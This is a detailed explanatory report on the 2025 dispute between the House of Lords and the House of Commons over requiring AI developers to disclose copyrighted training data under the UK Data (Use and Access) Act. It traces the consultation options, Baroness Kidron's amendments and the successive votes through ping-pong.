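# The House of Lords and AI copyright: the dispute over the UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025

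## What was the dispute about, and why did it arise in a data bill?

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is a United Kingdom law on data protection, digital identity and data sharing. Between January and June 2025, while it was still a bill, the two Houses of Parliament fought over artificial intelligence and copyright, a subject the government had not included in it. The House of Lords, the unelected chamber, voted repeatedly to make AI developers disclose which copyright works they had used to build their models and how they had obtained them. The House of Commons, where the Labour government had a large majority, removed the requirement each time. The final Act requires the government to report on the subject but does not include the disclosure requirement for developers.

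Developers train chatbots and image generators on very large collections of text, pictures and sound, much of it in copyright. Writers, musicians and publishers want the right to refuse this use or charge for it, while developers want cheap access without legal risk. Ministers had economic reasons to please both. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the UK government consultation paper at the centre of the dispute, put the creative industries' contribution to the economy at £124.8 billion a year and cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could eventually raise productivity by up to 1.5 percentage points annually.

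Baroness Kidron, a film director and crossbencher (a member of the Lords who belongs to no party group), led the peers. Her main ally from a political party was Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrats' science spokesperson in the Lords. Lord Berkeley of Knighton, a composer and another crossbencher, also supported her. For the government, Peter Kyle, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, had overall charge of the Bill, and Baroness Jones of Whitchurch was the minister who took it through the Lords. Chris Bryant, whose title Parallel Parliament (2025) gives as Minister for Data Protection and Telecoms, argued for it in the Commons. Viscount Camrose, a Conservative, was the minister for both AI and intellectual property until his party lost the 2024 election, and then spoke for the opposition.

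### The law on copying for training

Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the copyright owner of a book, song, photograph or film has the sole right to copy it or to let others do so. Training an AI model involves copying because the developer gathers works, often with crawlers (software that automatically visits websites and copies their content), and stores them in a dataset. A copy made in the UK needs the owner's licence unless an exception in the Act covers it.

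The nearest copyright exception is section 29A, which covers text and data mining, the use of software to find patterns in large bodies of material. It allows a person with lawful access to a work to copy it for this analysis, but only for non-commercial research. It does not cover a company that trains a model in order to sell it.

Baroness Jones gave the Lords the same account in November 2024, saying that anyone copying protected work needed a licence "unless a specific copyright exception applies". A peer quoted her answer in a later debate, which Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* reproduces. A month after her answer, the government published a consultation paper in which it called the application of copyright law to AI training "disputed". The two statements are compatible because people disputed how far the general rule reached, while the rule itself was not really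 in doubt.

Some developers argued that existing exceptions covered them. Others could say that they trained their models abroad. Copyright law applies in the country where the copying happens, so a developer that copies British novels onto servers in the United States may not be liable under UK law. Ministers wrote that the leading developers were training abroad, where the rules were clearer or looser. Copyright owners often could not find out whether a dataset contained their work, because developers disclosed little about their sources, and it was hard to sue without evidence of copying. The picture agency Getty Images was then suing Stability AI, which makes an image generator, in the High Court, but ministers expected the courts to take several years to settle these questions and decided not to wait.

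Kidron rejected the claim that the law was uncertain. In her *Submission to the Data (Use and Access) Bill*, she wrote that AI firms were already responsible for seeking a licence, and that her amendments would leave that responsibility in place while making sure they complied. The peers therefore disagreed with ministers, who thought the law needed changing, about what the problem was. Kidron thought the existing law needed to be enforced.

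### The consultation and its four options

This was the second attempt to change the law. Conservative ministers consulted in 2021 and then decided on a broad exception that would have let anyone mine copyright works for any commercial purpose, with no way for owners to opt out, according to *UK Government consultation on copyright and AI* (2024), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. They abandoned it after intense lobbying from the creative industries, according to *UK government launches consultation on AI and copyright*, by the law firm Reed Smith.

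Labour's consultation ran for ten weeks, from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. It offered four options, numbered from zero.

| Option | Rule for training | The government's view in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The law stays as it is | Owners still struggle to enforce their rights, and developers, small ones above all, still face legal risk |
| 1 | Developers need an express licence in every case, and firms serving the UK cannot avoid this by training abroad | Owners gain control, but the UK becomes less attractive than the EU or the US, and some of the best models might not reach the UK market |
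| 2 | A broad exception allows data mining for any purpose, with few or no restrictions | Developers gain access, but owners lose control and payment, and the UK might breach its treaty obligations |
| 3 | An exception allows data mining unless the owner has reserved the right, with transparency measures alongside | Preferred |

Option 3, the opt-out exception, would have allowed commercial training on any work the developer could lawfully access, including anything openly available on the internet. Owners could exclude a work by reserving their rights in a machine-readable form, and a developer who wanted that work would then have to buy a licence. Ministers took the model from Article 4 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive. They hoped that large publishers would reserve their rights and sell licences, while developers trained freely on less valuable material whose owners had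 not opted out.

Creators objected that the opt-out exception would change the default. Under existing law, owners who do nothing keep the right to refuse commercial training, but under the exception they would lose it. Their protection would then depend on how easy it was to opt out, and the government acknowledged difficulties with this in its own paper. The most widely used tool is robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator lists what crawlers should leave alone. More than half of news publishers were already using it to block the main AI crawlers. But it works on whole sites, not individual works, and it cannot distinguish a crawler that indexes pages for a search engine from one that gathers training data. A reservation on one copy of a photograph also does not cover copies that people have posted elsewhere. The UK government conceded that in the EU it was not always clear what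 counted as a valid reservation, or whether the rule had led to more licensing.

Ministers answered that they would not introduce the exception without workable opt-out tools and transparency measures. In the foreword they called greater transparency from developers a "prerequisite". The government therefore could not easily argue later in Parliament that disclosure was a bad idea, and had to argue instead that this was the wrong time or place to require it.

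The consultation received about 11,500 responses. Kidron told the Lords on 2 June 2025 that the vast majority were from creative companies and individuals (Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025)). By then the government had partly retreated. Baroness Jones told the same sitting that Kyle regretted naming a preferred option, because it made the government appear to have taken a side too early, and that ministers now had an open mind.

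### What the Bill was for

The government introduced the Data (Use and Access) Bill in the Lords on 23 October 2024, eight weeks before the consultation opened. It largely reworked the Conservatives' Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, which fell when the 2024 general election was called (Wilkins, 2025, *The Data (Use and Access) Bill is introduced*). The government expected the new bill to generate £10 billion over ten years, according to Computing's *UK Data Use and Access Bill reduces safeguards say peers*.

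The bill covered a wide mix of subjects. The UK government's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Explanatory Notes* (2024) begin with smart data schemes, which let customers tell a company, such as a phone provider, to pass their data to an authorised third party, which might use it to find a cheaper tariff. The bill also provided for a public register of firms that verify people's identity online, with a trust mark for those that meet the standard. Other parts created a digital map of underground pipes and cables and an electronic register of births and deaths, changed data protection law, and replaced the existing regulator with a new Information Commission. Smaller provisions dealt with NHS information standards, smart meters and the data that online services must keep after a child's death.

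None of the Bill's 138 clauses mentioned copyright, and the Bill did not regulate AI developers as such. Computing's report on the Bill's first full debate in the Lords, on 19 November 2024, noted that AI measures were conspicuously absent.

### How a bill passes, and what ping-pong is

A government bill can start in either House. First reading is a formality. Members debate the bill's general purpose at second reading and go through it clause by clause in committee. They can amend it again at report stage, and third reading in the Lords is for tidying up the text. The bill then goes through the same stages in the other House. If the second House changes anything, the bill returns to the first, and the Houses exchange messages about the points on which they still differ, a process called ping-pong. Each can accept what the other has done, reject it or offer a substitute, called an amendment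 in lieu. Ping-pong ends when both Houses agree on one text, which becomes law on receiving Royal Assent, the monarch's formal approval. The Commons usually prevails, helped by its claim to the final say on public money and by the risk that a complete deadlock will kill the bill.

The Data Bill had its committee stage in the Lords in December 2024 and its report stage in January 2025. The Commons returned it with changes on 7 May, and the two Houses sent the bill back and forth into June.

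### Why the peers used this Bill

AOP's *Government Must Act Against Copyright Theft By AI Firms* (2024) shows that Kidron had tabled her copyright amendments by 10 December 2024, a week before the consultation opened. Clement-Jones and Lord Stevenson, a former Labour spokesperson on science and technology, had signed them. The Bill's third reading in the Lords was on 5 February 2025, according to UK Parliament's *Lords tidies up Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025), twenty days before the consultation closed. Peers who wanted to change the Bill in its ordinary Lords stages therefore had to vote before ministers had collected the responses. Baroness Jones later conveyed Kyle's regret that the Bill and the consultation had "collided".

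Ministers had said only that they would consider the case for legislation after the consultation, and gave no date. No government bill on AI was before Parliament. If developers were copying works every day, as Kidron insisted, every month without disclosure added to the copying that owners could not trace.

Starting the Bill in the Lords also suited the peers, because they could add their clauses before the Commons had seen it, and the government would then have to remove them in public. The government could not count on blocking the clauses in the Lords, where no party has a majority. *Government Defeat in Lords* (Policy Commons, 2024) records a vote on 11 March 2024, shortly before Labour took office, when the House had 782 members, including 274 Conservatives, 169 Labour, 81 Liberal Democrats and 180 crossbenchers. The Conservative government lost by 209 to 193. A Labour government with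 little more than a fifth of the House was at least as vulnerable to defeat, especially on a subject where Conservatives, Liberal Democrats and crossbenchers agreed.

That 2024 defeat came on the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill, which some of the same people had used for their first attempt to legislate on AI and copyright. The bill let the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition regulator, set rules of conduct for the most powerful digital firms, including rules to stop a firm from using data unfairly. Amendment 30 would have added the words "or copyright works without permission". Clement-Jones argued that infringement is hard to prove because the infringer holds the evidence or the evidence does not last. He said a duty to ask first would help, since an owner could at least show that nobody had asked.

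Kidron spoke for the amendment on 22 January 2024 (Parallel Parliament, *Grand Committee*, 2024). She said AI firms preferred asking forgiveness to asking permission, and that Parliament should reverse this. She also spoke of letting people opt out and share in the gains, a weaker demand than the one she made a year later. Camrose, then the minister, replied that the regulator could already deal with copyright where it affected competition, that existing law gave owners a robust framework, and that other parts of government were doing wider work on AI and copyright.

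Baroness Jones, who was on the opposition front bench that day, hoped that, before the bill left the Lords, members could agree wording to "deliver that long-overdue copyright protection that we all seek". Kidron read most of that sentence back to her on 2 June 2025, when Jones was the minister resisting a copyright amendment. Kidron also said that the first version of her own amendment dated from the earlier bill. However, UK Parliament's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill Marshalled List of Amendments* lists Amendment 30 under Clement-Jones's name alone, and Jones had said just before the quoted words that she did not know whether it was the right amendment in the right place. She had not promised a transparency rule, but she had wanted Parliament to act during that bill's passage. In government, she was asking peers to wait for a separate process, much as Camrose had asked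 her to.

In 2025 the government repeatedly replied that peers had picked the wrong bill, because this one did not change copyright law. Kidron answered that ministers had promoted the bill as a way to unlock the power of data for economic growth, and that a market in licensed works would do that. This argument is weak, because ministers say something similar about many bills. Her stronger argument was that the officials who advise each House on whether an amendment falls within a bill's scope had raised no objection.

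## What did the Lords first write into the Bill in January 2025?

Kidron proposed the first version of her copyright clauses at the Bill's committee stage on 18 December 2024, the day after ministers opened their consultation. Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* records three amendments. One required ministers to set out what operators of crawlers and general-purpose AI models (those built for many tasks, like the ones behind chatbots) must do to comply with UK copyright law. The other two required operators to identify their crawlers and disclose the works they had taken. Kidron attacked the opt-out exception, asking whether shopkeepers should have to opt out of shoplifters.

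Lord Vallance, a minister in Kyle's department, replied for the government. Kidron had complained that the consultation offered no way to keep the existing law and make it workable through transparency, and he pointed her to option 1, strict licensing. He also said the ongoing court cases showed that owners' rights were unclear. Kidron answered that if a chatbot could write the opening chapter of a Stephen King novel, it must have absorbed one. Her argument is that copying happened, but it does not settle whether the copying was lawful. She then withdrew the amendments because peers cannot vote in Grand Committee, where this stage took place.

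At report stage, where peers can vote, Kidron came back with six amendments. UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Second Marshalled List of Amendments* (2025), dated 24 January, gives their full text. Clement-Jones and Lord Freyberg, a crossbencher, signed all six, and Stevenson signed five. The main addition since December was enforcement. Amendments 61 to 65 became clauses 135 to 139 of the Bill that went to the Commons, and Amendment 44A became clause 95(1).

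### What each clause required

The duties on developers would not have applied until the Secretary of State made regulations, which clauses 135 to 138 required. Kidron told peers that the amendments could protect creators' income "in a matter of weeks", according to Parallel Parliament's *Report (2nd Day)*, but they gave the Secretary of State up to six months to put draft regulations before Parliament, and both Houses then had to approve the draft under the affirmative procedure.

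| Clause | Who would owe the duty | To whom | On breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135: compliance with copyright law | Operators of crawlers and general-purpose models with UK links | Copyright owners | No penalty stated; owners could sue for infringement |
| 136: crawler identity, separate crawlers, search results | The same operators | Anyone, for the disclosures; copyright owners, for the rest | Regulator's orders and fines; claims by owners |
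| 137: works used | The same operators | Copyright owners | Regulator's orders and fines; claims by owners |
| 138: enforcement | The Information Commission, the data protection regulator | Copyright owners and the public | Parliament could criticise its record, using the report under clause 95(1) |
| 139: technical solutions | The Secretary of State | Copyright owners, who would receive guidance | No penalty stated |

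To cover developers who trained abroad, clause 135 required operators to comply with UK copyright law wherever the copying took place, as long as their service had links with the UK. The test came from the Online Safety Act 2023, under which a service has such links if it has a significant number of UK users or the UK is one of its target markets. The duty applied throughout a model's life, from gathering data and training to fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches fresh documents to answer a user's question. The News Media Association, which represents news publishers and had briefed Kidron, particularly wanted retrieval covered. In evidence to MPs in March 2025, it said that search products such as Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity depend on articles newer than the models behind them.

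Kidron presented the clause as keeping the existing law. That was a fair description for training in Britain, but the clause went further for training abroad. It would have applied UK law to copying that might have been lawful where it happened. The News Media Association itself wrote of expanding the copyright framework to cover every generative model marketed in the UK.

Under clause 136, operators would have had to publish each crawler's name, the company responsible for it, its purposes, the companies that received its data and a contact for complaints. They would also have had to update these details whenever they changed. Naming the recipients mattered because a developer can buy scraped data without running a crawler.

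The same clause required separate crawlers for search indexing, model training and retrieval. The News Media Association explained that Google used one crawler both for ordinary search results and for AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries it places above them, so a publisher could not refuse the summaries and stay in the search results. Separate crawlers would let a publisher block the one used for summaries and admit the one used for search, but a search company could still rank the publisher lower for doing so. The clause therefore also required that blocking a crawler not make an owner's content harder to find in a search engine.

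Clause 137 required operators to disclose the web addresses their crawlers had visited, the text and data used in training, where it came from, how and when they obtained it, and enough information to identify individual works. They had to update these disclosures every month.

How much the public would have seen is less clear. In written evidence to the Commons committee, Kidron said that owners would learn whether their own work had been used "and nothing else". The News Media Association suggested a procedure like the subject access request in data protection law, by which a person asks a company what information it holds about them. An owner would ask the developer first and go to the regulator only if the developer refused. The clause left the form of publication to ministers, so they could have limited disclosure in this way, but nothing in the clause required them to, and its list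 of required disclosures covered much more than whether one owner's work had been used.

Clause 138 let the regulator use its existing powers under the Data Protection Act 2018 to demand information, inspect a company's compliance, order it to act or stop acting, and fine it. The maximum fine was the higher one in that Act, £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. Any copyright owner harmed by a failure to disclose could also sue for damages and ask a court for an injunction. Both the regulator and copyright owners could take action against companies operating from abroad.

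These powers covered only clauses 136 and 137. A developer that copied a thousand novels without a licence and then published an accurate list of them would have complied with the disclosure rules, so the regulator could not have fined it under clause 138. The novelists would have had to sue for infringement.

Clause 139 gave ministers 18 months to review tools, such as watermarks, for preventing or detecting unauthorised scraping, and to issue guidance. The News Media Association stressed that copyright owners would not have to use these tools to keep their rights, whereas under an opt-out they would.

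### How the clauses worked together, and why the data regulator was to enforce them

Suppose a newspaper noticed an unfamiliar crawler on its website. Under clause 136, it could find out who ran the crawler and for what purpose, and block it without disappearing from search results. If it suspected that a developer had already taken its articles, it could get the evidence under clause 137. It could then offer a licence or sue, and clause 135 would prevent the developer from arguing in its defence that it had trained the model in California. If the developer didn't disclose its sources, the newspaper could complain to the regulator or sue over that failure.

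Neither the clauses on disclosure nor those on overseas training would have been enough alone, because copyright owners lacked both evidence of copying and a clear claim against developers who trained abroad. Kidron hoped that developers subject to both sets of clauses would find it cheaper to buy licences.

The UK has no copyright regulator with powers of this kind, and owners normally enforce their rights themselves in court, which is expensive. Viscount Colville, a crossbencher and television producer, told the Lords that *The New York Times* had spent $7.6 million in the first nine months of its case against OpenAI and Microsoft. A public regulator would help owners who cannot afford such a case.

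Kidron chose the Information Commissioner's Office, which the Bill was already turning into the Information Commission, because it had studied scraping. In 2024 it consulted on the use of personal data to train generative AI and concluded that scraping for this purpose was high-risk and invisible to the people affected. Kidron argued that one regulator could examine the same scraping under both data protection and copyright law, so companies would not have to deal with two.

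The choice of regulator had drawbacks. Knowing how crawlers collect personal data did not make it expert in who owns a photograph or whether a licence covers it. *Status update on the UK's new Data (Use and Access) Bill*, by the law firm RPC, reports that the regulator said nobody had consulted it about the role. Ministers objected that nobody had costed the work, and Kidron replied that the expense would be small compared with the value of the industry at stake. Clement-Jones, who had signed the enforcement amendment, told the Lords on the day of the vote that the regulator had a poor record on enforcement and was reluctant to issue fines. Clause 95(1) partly addressed this concern by requiring the regulator to assess, in its report to Parliament, how well it had performed its new duties.

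### The debate and vote of 28 January 2025

Every backbencher who spoke in the debate supported the amendments. Baroness Butler-Sloss, a retired judge, said she could not remember another occasion when she had heard no one support the government. Stevenson spoke against his own party's position, and Lord Arbuthnot, a former Conservative chief whip, said the speeches had persuaded him.

Baroness Stowell, a Conservative who had chaired the Lords communications committee, made the most useful argument for the package, which was that the amendments could work with either an opt-in or an opt-out system. The text supports her, because clause 135 required compliance with UK copyright law but did not fix what that law should say. If Parliament had later created an opt-out exception, developers would have had to follow it and still disclose their sources. The Earl of Devon, an intellectual property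 lawyer, gave more qualified support. He thought the amendments would not strictly be necessary if Parliament let the courts apply existing law, and he expected an authoritative ruling by the summer.

Vallance agreed with the aims of the amendments. He said creators should know who was using their work and be able to block crawlers. But he called it premature to choose specific solutions while the consultation was open, and promised to report to the House soon after it closed. Freyberg had asked him to confirm that transparency would not depend on creating an opt-out exception. Vallance praised transparency but did not confirm this.

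Kidron answered that using copyright law to protect property could not be premature, since Parliament had passed its first copyright statute more than 300 years earlier. She also doubted that ministers could call the consultation open when they had named a preferred option. Vallance insisted that they would consider every proposal on its merits. Stowell's point was a better reply to Vallance than either of Kidron's, because it meant Parliament could require disclosure at once and choose between opt-in and opt-out later.

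He also objected to the drafting. He said that crawling was not the only way developers obtained training data, and that the rules might burden small businesses and individuals too heavily or fail to keep up with new technology. His point about crawling was only partly right, since clause 137 covered all text and data used to train a general-purpose model, including how the developer had obtained it. His concern about small operators was better founded, because the clauses made no exception for them and set no minimum size. A small firm running a crawler could have faced the same paperwork as Google unless the regulations exempted it.

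His broadest objection was that Britain could not control AI training elsewhere. Japan and Singapore placed few restrictions on it, he said, and American courts were deciding case by case. If the UK adopted the strictest law in the world, he argued, developers would keep using British works abroad, building AI in Britain would become harder, and British users would lose access to foreign models. Kidron said she had heard similar warnings about data protection, online safety and competition law. She added that strong copyright could attract business, and cited the French television company Canal+, which had given British copyright law as one reason for listing its shares in London. Neither offered evidence of how many AI companies would withdraw.

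Ministers had little evidence on costs either. Several peers complained that the government had not assessed the economic effect of its preferred option. Vallance replied that the government had published an initial assessment with the consultation, but accepted that more evidence was needed. Kidron said the document she had seen amounted to eight bullet points. Her own arithmetic was poor, however, because she set a possible gain from AI of £47 billion a year against the full £126 billion a year that the creative industries contributed, as if the government's proposal would wipe them out.

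Camrose, speaking for the Conservatives, said the consultation was "in mid-flight" and should be allowed to finish. His own amendment would have kept almost all of the Act from coming into force until ministers published a technical standard for watermarking licensed content. He offered to drop it if Vallance promised a plan for such a standard. Vallance said the government would support work on standards but gave no date.

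Both front benches were telling their members not to support Kidron, and she said she expected to lose, but she won by 145 votes to 126. The Lords formally voted on Amendment 44A, the reporting requirement, because it came first in the Bill, and the other five amendments were added with it.

### How the Commons took the clauses out

In the Commons second reading debate in February 2025, Bryant began making the case for removing the clauses. According to Parallel Parliament's *All 5 Chris Bryant contributions to the Data (Use and Access) Act* (2025), he said it felt odd to settle part of the argument over AI and copyright in a data bill. He also objected that the clauses left ministers to write the law in regulations, when MPs ought to examine the details in a bill. This second objection was serious because Clause 135 allowed the regulations to do anything an Act of Parliament could do, and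 MPs can approve or reject regulations but cannot normally amend them.

Pete Wishart, a Scottish National Party MP, replied that he had no objection to regulations if they achieved the right result. He asked whether Bryant wanted MPs to give up protections already in this Bill for a later one that might contain the same things. Bryant denied this and said the government first needed a concrete idea of what transparency should look like. He announced two working groups of creative and AI companies, one of them on transparency.

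The two sides also disagreed about what the clauses did. Bryant said that they changed copyright law. Sir John Whittingdale, a former Conservative minister who had taken the previous government's data bill through the Commons, said that they clearly stated what their supporters believed the law already was. Bryant's description was more accurate for overseas training, while Whittingdale's suited the disclosure clauses, which did not change anyone's copyright.

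The Bill then went to a public bill committee, a small group of MPs in which the governing party has a majority. The government tabled amendments 22 to 27 to delete Kidron's provisions, and the committee removed the provisions on 11 March. Bryant said that ministers supported many of the Lords' changes in principle but that the changes could not be part of this legislation (Hersey, 2025, *UK government ditches AI copyright protection proposals from data bill*, for the news service MLex). He pointed to the thousands of consultation responses.

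Opposition MPs tried to reverse the decision, and by late April they had tabled the whole deleted chapter again for the Commons report stage, according to Hersey (2025) in *Lawmakers' amendments establish next step in UK AI copyright battle*. The crawler clause, as reproduced by Westminster Brief, copied the Lords' wording, including the single contact for complaints. DecisionMarketing's *Data reforms inch closer but Govt fails to defuse AI row* reported that Victoria Collins, a Liberal Democrat MP, led the attempt on 7 May and lost by 287 votes to 88. Her party had 72 MPs, so few Conservatives can have voted with her. The Conservative front bench had not backed the clauses in the Lords either.

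That day the government introduced its own reporting clauses, including a duty to publish the kind of economic assessment that peers had demanded in January (Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 7th May 2025* (2025)). The Bill returned to the Lords without any of Kidron's six provisions, and she replaced them with a single new clause, Amendment 49B.

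## How did the peers' demand change from round to round?

During ping-pong, between 12 May and 11 June 2025, peers put forward four more versions of the transparency requirement, labelled 49B, 49D, 49F and 49U. Kidron moved the first three and Berkeley the last. The number comes from Commons Amendment 49, with which MPs had deleted clause 137, the January clause on disclosing training works. Each new text or formal reason took a further letter, and the letters in between mostly belong to the government's substitutes and the reasons for rejecting the peers' texts. UK Parliament's *Marshalled List of Motions to be Moved on Consideration of Commons Amendments* gives all four versions in full.

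The Lords figures below are from the official division records, beginning with UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025) for 12 May. The first three Commons figures are from Beyond the Vote, a website that republishes Parliament's voting data, beginning with its *Data (Use and Access) Bill CCLM* (2025) for 14 May. The 10 June figure is from TheyWorkForYou's *House of Commons* (2025), which counts the names of the MPs who voted. Its list for 14 May was three names short of the official total, so the official figure for 10 June may also differ slightly.

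| Text and date | Core duty | Deadline | Enforcement | Lords vote | Commons response and vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49B, 12 May | Developers publish information on their training data, let owners find every work of theirs in it, and identify their crawlers | Draft regulations within 12 months of the Act | Compulsory, with fines | 272 to 125 | Rejected 14 May, 297 to 168 |
| 49D, 19 May | Developers give owners information that shows whether and how they used their works | Draft regulations within six months of the government's report | Optional | 289 to 118 | Rejected 22 May, 195 to 124 |
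| 49F, 2 June | The Secretary of State makes a statement on infringement and publishes a draft bill on transparency | Within three months of the report | The draft bill must provide for it | 242 to 116 | Rejected 3 June, 317 to 185 |
| 49F again, 4 June | The same; the Lords insist | The same | The same | 221 to 116 | Rejected again 10 June, with substitutes offered, 303 to 189 |
| 49U, 11 June | Developers publish a list of the unlicensed works they used and how they got them | None stated | None stated; Berkeley relied on private lawsuits | Withdrawn without a vote | None |

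One example shows how the versions differed. A novelist owns the copyright in her book and has never licensed it for AI. An American developer sells a model in the UK, and she wants to know whether the company trained it on her book. The dates in the example are counted from the day the Bill received Royal Assent, 19 June 2025 (Vaz, 2025), and the day ministers published the report on copyright and AI, 18 March 2026, although a different amendment might have changed the timetable.

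### 12 May: publication, with fines

In 49B, Kidron kept the main demand from January, that developers disclose what they had trained on, but dropped much of the rest. The largest loss was clause 135, which would have required developers who trained abroad to comply with UK copyright law. Under 49B, they would only have had to disclose what they had used. Kidron also dropped the requirement for separate search and AI crawlers, the guarantee that a website could block an AI crawler without becoming harder to find in a search engine, and copyright owners' right to sue over a failure to disclose. The amendment no longer named the Information Commission as the enforcer, and it gave ministers 12 months instead of six to produce draft regulations.

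The remaining demands were heavy. Ministers had to make regulations covering any trader that offered an AI model through a service with UK links, judged by its UK users and target markets as in January. The trader had to publish information about the text and data used at every stage, from pre-training (the first and largest phase, when a model learns from general material) to retrieval. It also had to provide "an effective mechanism" for copyright owners to identify each of their works that it had used. For each crawler or similar program, it had to give the name, the legal entity responsible and the purpose. The January version had also required the names of the companies that received a crawler's data and a contact for complaints.

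Amendment 49B was wider than the January clauses in two respects. It covered any AI model, while clause 137 had covered only general-purpose ones. It also allowed ministers to place the duty on a "data holder", meaning anyone who processed the trader's data in the course of business. This might have included a company that prepared a training dataset for the developer.

Kidron took the terms "trader", "data holder" and "business data" in her clause from the smart data part of the Bill, along with that part's provisions on enforcement, investigation and fines. This made it harder for ministers to maintain their argument that copyright did not belong in a data bill.

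Other changes matched objections raised at earlier stages. Vallance had worried in January about the burden on small businesses, and 49B let ministers apply lighter rules to small companies and micro-entities, the smallest class of company in UK law. Ministers could also treat companies registered in the UK differently from foreign ones. Bryant had complained that the January clauses let ministers do by regulation anything an Act of Parliament could do, and 49B contained no such wording.

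Under 49B, the novelist could have used the developer's search mechanism to find out whether the developer had trained on her book. Ministers would have had to put draft regulations before Parliament by 19 June 2026. Both Houses would then have had to approve them, and 49B did not say how soon afterwards developers had to comply, so she could hardly have counted on an answer before the second half of 2026. If the developer refused, she could have complained to whichever body the regulations made responsible, which could have investigated and fined the developer.

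Confirmation that the developer had copied her book would have helped her less than in January, because clause 135 had gone. If the developer had copied it in the UK, she could have sued with good evidence. If it had copied the book in California, she would have had the evidence but no clear claim under UK law. She might have had to sue in an American court, or use the information to press for a licence. All four versions had this limit, and peers never tried to restore clause 135 during ping-pong.

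MPs rejected 49B on 14 May. The only formal reason they gave, in UK Parliament's *Commons Insistence and Disagreement with Lords Amendments with Reasons*, was that the amendment "would involve charges on public funds". That reason rests on financial privilege, so the peers could not tell from it what kind of transparency rule the government might accept.

### 19 May: information in a form chosen by ministers

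Kidron returned five days later with 49D, which was little more than half as long. She told the Lords on 2 June that ministers had removed a comprehensive scheme with enforcement as "too comprehensive", so the next amendment had followed the government's own timeline and scope (Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate*).

The new text no longer required developers to publish anything, build a search mechanism or identify their crawlers, and it no longer let ministers place the duty on a separate data holder. Regulations had to make developers give copyright owners "clear, relevant, accurate and accessible information" that would let the owners identify the use of their works and how the developer had accessed them. Ministers would have decided what that meant in practice, and could have chosen a public register, a search tool or a system for answering individual requests.

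This was less of a retreat than it looks, because the information still had to let owners identify the use of *their* works, and a general description of the developer's sources would probably not have been enough. Kidron also brought back the requirement to disclose how the developer had obtained a work, which had been in the January clauses but not expressly in 49B. This could matter a great deal for a book, because a developer that had bought a copy would be in a different position from one that had downloaded it from a pirate site.

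She gave up more on enforcement. 49B required the regulations to provide for it, and 49D changed this to "may". A minister could have complied with 49D by imposing a duty on developers with no penalty for ignoring it. Making enforcement optional reduced the spending the amendment would require, which the Commons had given as its reason for rejecting 49B. But MPs were told from the Speaker's chair on 22 May that 49D still engaged financial privilege, according to Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025).

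Kidron's other concession was on timing. Ministers had said that they could not legislate before they had studied the consultation responses and reported, so she gave them six months after the report's publication to produce draft regulations. When the Lords voted, the report was not due until 12 months after the Act. The regulations might therefore not have reached Parliament until 18 months after Royal Assent, rather than the six months she had asked for in January.

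Ministers would thus have known the results of their consultation before they had to write the rules. Their complaint about prejudging it was weaker against 49D than against 49B, but it still had some force, because they would have had to impose a transparency duty whatever the report concluded. Kidron later called 49D a power to make regulations in the government's "own image". It did give ministers freedom over the content, but it said they "must" make the regulations, which made it a duty rather than just a power.

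The novelist would have been entitled to learn whether the developer had used her book and how the developer had got it. The report was published on 18 March 2026, so ministers would have had until 18 September 2026 to produce the draft regulations, three months later than under 49B. She would then have waited for both Houses to approve them and for the duty to begin. If the developer had refused to tell her, she could have complained to an enforcer, provided ministers had appointed one. Otherwise, 49D gave her no remedy of her own, and she would still have had to sue for infringement with little evidence.

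UK Parliament's *Commons Disagreement with Lords Amendment with a Reason* shows that MPs rejected Lords Amendment 49D on 22 May for the same reason as before, stated in the same words.

### 2 and 4 June: a statement and a draft bill

Kidron said the objection to 49D was that it came "too soon". Her next text no longer required any rule for developers. UK Parliament's *Motion to be Moved on Consideration of Commons Reason*, dated 27 May, contains the wording that peers passed as 49F six days later.

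The amendment would have placed two duties on the government, both due within three months of the report. The first was a statement to the Commons on copyright infringement in AI training. The Secretary of State would have had to give a view on the scale of the infringement, at home and abroad, and on its effect on the economy and copyright owners. The statement would also have had to cover whether infringement by foreign developers put British AI companies at a disadvantage, and whether existing powers were enough to stop it.

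The question about British AI companies was a response to Kyle, who, Kidron told the Lords, had called it unfair to privilege one sector over another. She replied that her campaign had worked with British AI firms throughout, and that letting the largest developers take material without paying would help them shut smaller rivals out of the market. By asking ministers to examine competition within the AI industry, 49F presented transparency as potentially helpful to developers too, at least those that paid for their material.

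The second duty was to publish a draft bill on transparency and send it to parliamentary committees for examination. Its content was stronger than 49D's. The draft had to require developers to disclose whether they had used a work, how they had accessed it and which third party, if any, had supplied the data, and it had to provide for enforcement. It could also require them to give information about their legal basis for using a work. But a draft bill has no legal effect, and 49F did not require the government to introduce an actual bill or to keep the draft's contents if it did.

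Amendment 49F's demand for draft legislation met several of the government's objections. Bryant had said in February that MPs should examine the details of such a scheme in a bill, and the amendment would have given them a draft of one. It also allowed ministers to report first, as they wanted. Publishing a draft would cost very little, and the Commons did not repeat its argument about public money. Its reason for rejecting 49F, numbered 49G, was the first to address the amendment's content. MPs held that the statement was unnecessary because the government already planned to publish an economic assessment and a report, and that three months was not an appropriate deadline for draft legislation.

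On 2 June Baroness Jones agreed with much of what Kidron wanted the statement to cover, and said the economic assessment would deal with it. However, she spoke of the scale of "unauthorised use", while the term in 49F was "infringement". Unauthorised copying is not always unlawful, so to put a figure on infringement, ministers would have had to take a position on which copying was illegal while the courts were still considering it. On 4 June Jones told peers that it was not appropriate for the government to comment on that litigation.

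She objected more strongly to the draft bill. She said it would fix the contents of legislation before the working groups and the consultation had done their work, and would signal to 11,500 respondents that their views did not matter. This was a fairer criticism of 49D than of 49F, because 49D would have led to binding rules, whereas a draft bill is published so that people can criticise it. 49F also called for an accompanying statement with ministers' view of the bill's effectiveness, so they could have said there that they expected it to be ineffective.

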